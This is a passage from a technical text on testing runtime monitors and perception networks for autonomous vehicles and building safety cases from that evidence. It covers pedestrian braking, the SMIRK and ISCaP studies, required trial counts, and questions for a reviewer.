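The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's hazard without a monitor. In the simplest version, S is 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 100 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor flags 60 of those misses and raises false alarms in 90 of the other 900 frames. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09.

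Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to three tasks and changed the definition of S and M to see how much it mattered.

| Task and monitor | What counts as a failure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, features from the classifier | Wrong label | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Small photographs, features from an autoencoder | Wrong label | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
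| Braking for a pedestrian | Detector error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Emergency landing of a drone | Accepting an unsafe landing zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not used |
| Emergency landing of a drone | Poor final choice of zone | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not used |

The photographs included copies with altered brightness. Based on the figures in the table, the monitor that used the classifier's features flagged about 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so it did no better than chance. The autoencoder monitor flagged 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones. It scored much better at detecting altered brightness, which is further evidence that detecting unusual images is a poor substitute for detecting errors.

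The braking test most closely resembles the pedestrian example. In the CARLA simulator, Guerin and colleagues had a person step out between parked cars in front of a car that used the YOLOv5 detector. They ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain, missing pixels and other disturbances. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detection boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. If it raised an alarm, the car stopped.

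In a frame-by-frame evaluation, the monitor caught about 76% of the detector's errors and raised false alarms in about 9% of the correct frames. But it prevented only half of the collisions and removed 80% of the driving time, because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A fallback that merely slowed the car would have reduced driving time less. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which exaggerates the safety gain.

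Collisions occurred in 15% of the runs, or about eight. Preventing four of eight is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so the experiment shows that the scoring method matters but gives only a rough estimate of how often this monitor prevents collisions.

In the drone test, rejecting a good landing zone could be dangerous if no other safe zone existed. A false alarm in a car is similarly dangerous when it makes the car stop in front of fast traffic. A false alarm can therefore lower S as well as M.

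### Three networks on unfamiliar streets

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) drew risk–coverage curves for street scenes. They tested three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, which consists mainly of German city scenes, and on three other driving datasets. Other researchers had trained the networks on Cityscapes. For each pixel, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues calculated the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and its typical outputs for the predicted class, and rejected the pixel if the distance exceeded a threshold.

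A segmentation can be partly right, so they defined risk as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives each network's coverage at 15% risk. The two DeepLab versions use different networks to extract features.

| Test images | Overlap before rejection | AUROC | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
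|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 86% | 46% | 93% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 43% |
| BDD100K (USA) | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

All three networks failed the requirement on A2D2 and BDD100K. On BDD100K, rejection reduced the best network's risk from about 43% to 29% at 50% coverage, which is still almost twice the limit. The AUROC fell as the networks became less accurate, so the distance identified errors least well on the images that contained the most errors. On several test sets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because the monitor was rejecting correct pixels and keeping wrong ones.

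Some of this decline may come from differences between the datasets. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, so a sensible answer can count as wrong, and some BDD100K cameras don't face forwards. Other features of the test make the results too favourable. Henriksson and colleagues spread the thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each test image, which they describe as infeasible in a moving car. Coverage of 50% could also leave out every pedestrian, since people occupy few pixels. For braking, the team would need a separate curve for pedestrians in the car's path.

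The datasets limit what anyone can test in this way. Henriksson's 2023 thesis gives the example of requiring that, in 99% of runs of ten consecutive frames, the overlap should fall below 80% in no more than two frames. He couldn't check this because the images were not labelled at a high enough frame rate.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. To claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

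At ten frames per second, 30,000 frames take only 50 minutes to record, but neighbouring frames are not independent. If pedestrians appear one at a time and each stays in view for two seconds, the recording contains at most 1,500 encounters. If each encounter counts as one trial, 1,500 encounters without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure rate per encounter.

The earlier calculation allowed the car to fail in at most 1 in 100 encounters, or 1 in 10,000 under a stricter alternative. The last column again assumes one emergency every 10,000 kilometres.

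| Permitted failures | Encounters needed with no failure | With one failure | Driving needed if no failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 million km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 million km |

If the team changes the network after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different network. Ordinary encounters with pedestrians provide trials much faster than emergencies do, because a detector can miss someone who is in no danger. But ordinary encounters may not include the hardest cases, such as a child running out from behind a van.

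The evidence from testing a monitor is limited more by the number of network failures in the test than by the number of frames. If the network fails in 30 encounters and the monitor flags all 30, it could still miss up to 9.5% of failures, at 95% confidence. Adding a million frames in which the network succeeds would make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise but wouldn't lower the 9.5% bound.

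#### Sampling by scene

Encounters can also depend on one another. Fifty people filmed at the same crossing on the same evening share street lamps and camera settings. When engineers calculate a confidence interval, they should resample whole scenes instead of single frames or people. They should also keep all recordings of a place in the same data split, as Cityscapes does with its cities.

Rare conditions need deliberate sampling, because a random sample of driving might contain too few of them to reveal a problem. Suppose half of the recorded encounters take place at night, and the network misses 2% of people by day and 20% at night. The average miss rate in the test is 11%. If only a tenth of real encounters happen at night, the rate on the road is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The test report should give the day and night rates as well as the weighted average.

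#### Reusing the test data

Each time engineers adjust a threshold after seeing the test results, the test becomes easier to pass. Suppose they try 20 versions of a system that all fail in exactly 1% of encounters, and test each on 300 new encounters. Each version has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If all versions are tested on the same 300 encounters, that chance is usually lower, but the best version's result is still too optimistic. Engineers can avoid this by choosing thresholds on one set of recordings, calibrating any conformal margin on a second, and testing once on a third set kept sealed until then.

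### Recordings, simulation, test tracks and fleets

No single source provides enough dangerous encounters with realistic images and known outcomes, so teams combine several.

| Source | What it tests well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | Errors on real images | The recording doesn't change when the system brakes |
| Simulation | Dangerous scenes and the effect of braking | The images may differ from those of a real camera |
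| Test track | The real camera, computer and brakes | Few people, places and kinds of weather |
| Customer fleet | Conditions that occur in actual use | Nobody may notice or label a miss |

Simulation lets engineers change one thing at a time. Henriksson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a monitor's response should stay the same when other cars change colour, but that heavy fog should trigger an alarm if fog is outside the ODD. Engineers can also run an identical scene with and without a monitor, as Guerin and colleagues did, which they can't do on a public road.

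The results may not apply to real images. Henriksson and colleagues found in 2024 that moving from one set of real street images to another reduced the overlap from about 80% to between 42% and 57% on BDD100K. That comparison involved no simulator, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a network behaves the same way on rendered and real images. In the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues, confidence became stable at about 13 metres both in simulation and on a real road when something partly hid the sign. But the obstacles and speeds differed, so this agreement is weak evidence that the simulator is realistic.

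A team can measure the gap between simulation and the road for its own detector by recreating recorded encounters in the simulator, with the same distances, light and clothing. The team should compare each encounter with its copy, and compare the margins as well as the detections, because similar miss rates can come from different misses. If the detector misses 12 of 100 people on the road and 11 of 100 in simulation, but misses only two of the same people in both, the simulator reproduces the miss rate but not its causes. It is then unlikely to show correctly how a margin behaves before a miss.

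Track tests can check the calculation of stopping distance, including delays that a simulator may omit. At one run every ten minutes, 300 runs would take 50 hours, but with the same few dummies on the same road, they would be far from 300 independent encounters. In a fleet, the system can run in the background while a person drives, and engineers can look for cases where the driver braked for a pedestrian the network had missed. This method overlooks pedestrians missed by both the driver and the network. It also depends on complete records, which Tesla told NHTSA it did not always have.

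### From error rates to the behaviour of the vehicle

Perception errors matter because of their effect on the vehicle, which depends on the order in which they occur. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* calculates this effect for the taxiing aircraft mentioned earlier, which uses an experimental Boeing network called TaxiNet to estimate its position and heading. The method divides positions into five bands and headings into three, giving 15 states. The aircraft has failed if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35° away from it.

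For each state, a table records how often the network gave each possible estimate on labelled images. In the dark, when the aircraft was near the centre and pointing straight ahead, the network estimated this correctly in 499 images but estimated that the aircraft was turned to one side in 621. The controller's response to each estimate and the resulting movement are known, so combining them with the table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one time step. Multiplying these probabilities repeatedly gives the probability of failure over a longer period.

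The next table gives the worst-case probability of failure over two stretches of 20 time steps each, assuming the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One error table pooled from all images | 30.7% |

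The pooled table makes the system look ten times worse than it is in bright light and much better than it is in the dark. A single average miss rate for a pedestrian detector can mislead in the same way.

The study also covers journeys where the order of lighting conditions isn't known in advance. Suppose that each stretch fails with probability at most ε from any permitted starting condition, and that an aircraft that doesn't fail ends the stretch in a permitted condition. Then the probability of failure within k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. In bright light with ε = 1%, the probability of failure within ten stretches is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the study proved the rule with ε = 30.6%, which gives a limit of 84% for five stretches. That limit is valid but too high to support a safety claim.

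#### What the proof assumes

The calculation treats the measured error rates as exact, although they come from a finite number of images. It also requires someone to list the relevant conditions in advance. According to the paper, the numbers come from simplified models and should be treated with caution.

For braking, the most doubtful assumption is that the current state and the lighting fully determine the chance of each error, because the state does not include whether the network has just missed the pedestrian. Engineers can add this information to the state.

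Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians by day, and the probability that it misses again after a miss is 0.5. At night, the figures are 30% and 0.8. The chance of five misses in a row, which counts as a failure, is 0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.6% by day and 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 12.3% at night. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, the car fails in 1.8% of all encounters, above the limit of 1%. Pooling the day and night data would give a miss rate of 12% and a repeat probability of 0.575, and the predicted failure rate would be only 1.3%.

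### A test plan for the pedestrian example

To bring this car from 1.8% down to 1%, a monitor has to prevent at least 44% of the failures. A tester could check whether a proposed measure achieves this in the following order:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the ODD, the braking rule, the fallback and the definition of a failure. Here, a failure is an encounter in which the detector misses the pedestrian in all five frames from 27.7 metres.
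2. Divide the recordings by place into a set for choosing the threshold and a sealed test set. The sealed set needs about 3,400 encounters in realistic proportions, so that it contains about 60 failures.
3. On the first set, plot risk–coverage curves separately for day, night and rain. Compare the measure with a trivial one, such as the average brightness of the image. If it does no better, stop.
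4. Choose the threshold and run the complete system in simulation, with real delays and braking. Calculate the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost from collisions and lost driving time. Recreate some recorded encounters to check the simulator.
5. Repeat a selection of these runs on a test track, including some in which the simulator predicts a narrow escape.
6. Open the sealed set and run the system once. Count a failure as prevented only if the alarm leaves enough time for the fallback to avoid the collision.
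7. Run the monitor in the background for 1,000 hours of new driving. With a limit of one false alarm every ten hours, accept at most 83 false alarms, which allows for chance if the alarms are independent.

The tester rejects the measure if the monitor prevents fewer than 34 of the 60 failures in step 6. A monitor that prevents only 44% of failures in the long run would have less than a 5% chance of reaching 34. After a rejection, the team may change the measure or the threshold, but it needs a new sealed set to test again.

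## Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one can be supported by evidence, such as a test result. Many teams draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge. For example, a reviewer can see in the diagram that the argument assumes missed detections in successive frames are independent, instead of having to find that assumption in a calculation.

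### A fragment for the pedestrian example

The top claim is that the car fails to stop in time in at most 1% of encounters where a pedestrian forces an emergency stop. The 1% is the illustrative limit used earlier. The claim covers dry urban roads by day and night, speeds up to 50 km/h, a pedestrian in view from 27.7 metres, and one specific version of the camera, network and monitor. The table divides the 1% among the possible causes of failure.

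| Claim | Failures allowed | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the detector rarely misses the pedestrian in all five frames | 2.5% of encounters, before the monitor acts | Sealed test recordings, counted by encounter | The recordings represent the road |
| Monitor: the alarm and fallback stop the car in time in at least 70% of those encounters | 0.75% | Alarms during actual misses, with simulated braking | The simulator reproduces misses and delays |
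| Distance: the car rarely brakes too late because it overestimates the distance to a detected pedestrian | 0.15% | Conformal margin for the bottom edge of the box, tests with a tilted camera | New pedestrians are exchangeable with the calibration set |
| Other causes: failures missing from the hazard analysis are rare | 0.10% | Review of the hazard analysis, records from cars in use | Engineers would notice such failures |

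The monitor has to prevent 70% of the failures here, which leaves 30% of 2.5%, or 0.75%, and the last three limits add up to 1%. The earlier test plan required the monitor to prevent 44%, because it allocated the whole limit to missed detections and made no allowance for sampling error.

A certified radius doesn't support any of these percentages, because it doesn't measure how many pedestrians the system misses. It can support the assumption that the recordings represent the road, but only for images almost identical to the recorded ones. An attack that hides a pedestrian with a tiny change to the image has a clearer role, as evidence against the detection claim.

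Confidence is relevant to several claims in the safety case. The score threshold determines which boxes count as detections, so it belongs in the context of the detection claim. The conformal margin supports the distance claim. If the monitor uses confidence scores, evidence that those scores can identify missed detections supports the monitor claim.

OOD evidence supports the monitor claim only if the team has counted how often the monitor raised an alarm during actual misses. An AUROC for separating strange images from ordinary ones doesn't support the 70% figure. OOD alarms from cars in use can also help with the claim about other causes by showing engineers scenes that the hazard analysis left out.

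### Multiplying the wrong rates

The detection and monitor claims combine by multiplication, and it is easy to multiply the wrong numbers. Suppose a network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the monitor's test report gives a detection rate of 95%. Multiplying 0.001 by the remaining 5% gives 5 unflagged misses in 100,000 encounters. But the 95% may be the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor flags, while the argument needs the share of the network's misses:

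P(miss and no alarm) = P(miss) × P(no alarm | miss).

If the monitor flags only 40% of the misses, 60 in 100,000 remain unflagged, twelve times as many. If the fallback also fails after 10% of the alarms, the total number of unhandled misses rises to 64 in 100,000.

A shared cause can produce this gap. For example, glare can wash out the pedestrian and the image features the monitor relies on. In the invented figures below, the monitor catches 95% of the misses in ordinary light.

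| Light | Encounters | Missed by the network | Flagged by the monitor | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glare | 99,000 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Glare | 1,000 | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Improving this monitor in ordinary light could remove at most two more misses. A simple rule that slows the car when many pixels are saturated, or when the sun is low and straight ahead, could address the other 58. The safety case should therefore list the conditions that could make the network fail, such as glare, condensation or a frozen camera image, and give evidence that the monitor still works in each. Gaps in training data can also make both fail together, for example if the network and the monitor were both trained on images without wheelchair users.

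A team can avoid multiplying the separate failure rates by counting the encounters in which the complete system, including the monitor and fallback, failed. The team still needs the separate rates to find out what to improve.

### From a crash limit to errors in single frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety cases for whole vehicles and for single networks often lack the argument that connects them. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills this gap in five steps:

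1. Set a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error.
2. Divide the limit among "hazardous misperception patterns", with a reserve for anything not listed. Each pattern combines a driving situation with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it.
3. For each pattern, multiply three rates: how often the situation occurs, how often the errors occur in it, and how often those errors lead to a crash.
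4. Divide the error rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes.
5. Calculate the probability of the whole sequence from the error rate in single frames, which engineers can measure on test images.

Each step is deductive, so if the limits at one level hold, the limit above them must also hold. Only the evidence at the lowest level requires generalising from samples.

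Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that uses the lidar detector PointPillars and approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine missed frames in a row, and the moving car must then go about five more frames without braking before a crash becomes possible. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. They measured the miss rate on KITTI and counted a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

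| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by how common each type of scene is gives a limit of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of it, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. Their limit is high because the test included only 67 crowded frames, so testing on more of them could reduce the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

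Salay and colleagues then multiply by the frequency of such approaches and get a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. They assume one approach every 500 metres, so the limit permits one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which is far too often for a safety claim.

Some of Salay and colleagues' assumptions make the limit too high, for instance that every intersection has a stopped car and that any 14 misses cause a crash. Their assumption that misses are independent makes it too low. If a detector that missed a car once missed it in every frame, the chance of a crash per approach would be about 7%, or 700 times as high. They acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars and that these need a different formula.

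The reserve for unlisted situations is also hard to justify. One proposal is to base it on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But human drivers caused those crashes, and a network may cause different kinds.

ISCaP does not directly use a boundary distance or a familiarity score. But engineers could treat "no alarm" as one of the conditions in step 4 and measure the miss rate in frames without an alarm. A useful monitor would lower that rate, and the reduction would carry through to the crash limit.

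### How far each kind of evidence reaches

A measured miss rate is only as reliable as the test that produced it. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) propose a separate confidence argument for each point where a safety case relies on evidence, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*. Each argument must show that if a result meets its target on the samples, the network also performs well enough on every input within the stated assumptions. They ask four questions about both ordinary test sets and a method that proves robustness around chosen images.

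| Question | Labelled test images | Proof of robustness to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the relevant faults? | It measures overall errors but may not reveal their systematic causes | It covers only the kind of change analysed |
| Does the result relate to performance on the road? | Yes, if the images match the road | The relationship is unclear |
| Are the samples representative? | They may share the training set's biases and lack rare cases | The search is exhaustive near each image, but the choice of images matters |
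| Does the result extend to untested inputs? | Only as far as the size and spread of the set allow | Burton and colleagues found no clear method |

Burton and colleagues also looked for counter-evidence inside a pedestrian detector they had trained on the street photographs of CityPersons. A test set with some partly hidden people may not be enough to show that the detector copes with occlusion. They found ten channels in the network's feature maps that responded mainly to the lower body, then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The channels had been active for 80% to 85% of the people, and masking reduced this to between 5% and 25%.

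Burton and colleagues see this as a reason to reassess whether the test set can reveal such faults, because a correct detection doesn't show which part of the body produced it. The experiment is weaker evidence that the detector fails. They chose the channels for their response to legs, so a drop was likely once the legs disappeared, and they don't report how many masked people the detector still found. A team could complete the experiment by counting the masked people it missed and then adding people behind parked cars to the test set.

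### The SMIRK safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish a complete safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the perception component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. The case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that builds the argument in six stages, from setting the scope of the case to deployment, and requires 34 documents and other items of evidence.

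SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then compares the region inside the detected box with the training data. If the region differs too much from that data, SMIRK doesn't brake.

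An alarm here cancels braking, whereas in the earlier pedestrian example it makes the car more cautious. Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract unnecessary emergency braking. The table gives their results on the verification images, which were not used in development.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
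|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, per image | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the autoencoder, which added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres. About 92% of these were images of a construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The autoencoder may have rejected him because he looked different from the people in the development data, which contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. SMIRK never accepts an object again after rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can cancel braking for the rest of an encounter.

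The last row of the table casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' report that the component met every requirement. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame runs, but they apply a limit of 3% in their results. The measured rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit.

The complete system did better in simulated driving. It began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for the simple shapes representing other objects. Two scenarios still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

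The evidence from the autoencoder also depends on which part of the image it receives. When given the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't distinguish the simple shapes from pedestrians. It could reject the shapes when given only the contents of the box. The final version uses only those contents, so it supports a claim about unfamiliar objects, and the team would need separate evidence that SMIRK can detect when it has left its ODD.

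### Driverless trains

Railway engineers rely more on the design of the whole system. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes the safety argument for a driverless regional train in the German project safe.trAIn. The argument has five parts: suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation, which includes OOD detection. The project considers a 1% failure rate appropriate for cases where the system has to act.

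Thomas and Conrad expect a single network to reach only a low level of safety integrity, so other components have to compensate for its remaining errors. For example, a conventional program can check the network's output, or the system can compare what it detects with a map and the train's measured position. They also recommend dividing the ODD into many small domains, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. In the pedestrian example, one domain could be "adult crossing from the right at night on a lit street". A gap in the data would then appear as an empty domain, but only if the team had thought to define that domain.

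Thomas and Conrad advise writing the safety case during development and recording how uncertain each argument is, so that the case can influence the design. For instance, if the SMIRK team had found the problem with the construction worker during development, it could have considered making the autoencoder's alarm slow the car instead of cancelling the braking.

### Supporting evidence or false assurance

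Burton and colleagues concluded in 2019 that existing ways of evaluating these networks gave evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case. Even a correct proof or 95% detection rate can give false assurance, because readers can mistake it for support of a different claim, especially when it appears beside the words "pedestrian" and "safe".

Defenders of these measures can answer that no single kind of evidence is sufficient for a perception network. Burton and colleagues themselves hope that a combination of methods could be convincing, and the railway project includes OOD monitoring for this reason. Margins can also reveal problems that don't show up in a count of errors, such as a pedestrian the network stops detecting when a few pixels change.

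A reviewer can test which view fits a particular case by deleting the measure and checking whether any limit in the argument changes. In the pedestrian fragment, deleting the counts of the monitor's alarms during misses raises the failures allowed for missed pedestrians from 0.75% to 2.5%, so the top claim fails. Deleting a certified radius changes none of the percentages. The radius may still be worth reporting as a check on the network, but a safety case that presents it as a main reason to trust the car gives false assurance.

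### Questions for a reviewer

The questions below start with the meaning of the numbers, because there is little point in discussing a threshold before knowing what it measures.

1. Which norm? A radius of 0.58 needs an image size, a pixel scale and the name of the network it applies to. The team should also show that no change within the radius can erase a small or faint pedestrian.
2. Which data? Ask how many separate people, places and failures the test contains, and how they differ from the training data. In SMIRK's internal tests, the autoencoder added only 20 misses within 50 metres. The extra 2,762 appeared when the verification data introduced people with other appearances.
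3. Which camera? The SMIRK images came from a simulated camera with 752 by 480 pixels and a clean lens. For a real car, the answer should include the lens, mounting height, range of tilt and image processing, and whether the recordings came from that same camera.
4. Who set the threshold, on which data and for what purpose? SMIRK's developers chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 to limit false detections on their validation images, and engineers from another company ran the verification. That separation is good practice. A reviewer should also compare every limit in the results with the written requirement.
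5. What would refute the claim? The team should write down the answer before the test. With 60 detector failures in a sealed test set, for example, it could agree to withdraw the monitor claim if the monitor prevents fewer than 49 of them. A system that prevents only 70% in the long run would have less than a 5% chance of reaching that number.

If the team can't answer the last question, no test result could change its conclusion, and the reviewer should reject the claim as written.

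### What to repeat after a change

A safety case applies to one version of the system in one domain. The table lists three common changes and what each affects in the pedestrian example.

| Change | Repeat | Keep, after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Miss rates and runs of misses, boundary distances, calibration, conformal margins, monitor thresholds, tests of the complete system | Hazard analysis, frequency of emergencies, braking tests |
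| New camera or mounting position | All the tests for a retrained network, plus the distance calculation, tilt tests and recordings | Hazard analysis, frequency of emergencies, braking tests |
| Wider ODD | Hazard analysis, frequency of emergencies, stopping distance, and all perception and monitor tests in the new conditions | Results for the old conditions, if the network and thresholds stay the same |

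Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP to limit the work that retraining creates. The team needs to remeasure only the error rates in single frames, and can then calculate the higher-level limits. This works only if the formula that connects frames to sequences still applies. A retrained network could miss people in fewer frames overall but miss the same person for longer, so the team should also remeasure runs of misses.

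A monitor can need new tests even if nobody has changed it. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, but its input is the contents of the detector's box, so a new detector that draws tighter boxes changes that input.

Widening the ODD can also invalidate evidence about the network, even if the network hasn't changed. If wet asphalt limits braking to 5 m/s², the distance at which the car must begin detecting the pedestrian rises from 27.7 to about 33 metres. With the much lower friction that Vassilev and colleagues assumed for wet roads, it would be about 54 metres. With the focal length used earlier, a 1.7-metre person is 61 pixels tall at 27.7 metres, but only about 51 at 33 metres and 31 at 54. The tests at 27.7 metres don't show whether the detector can find her at these smaller sizes.
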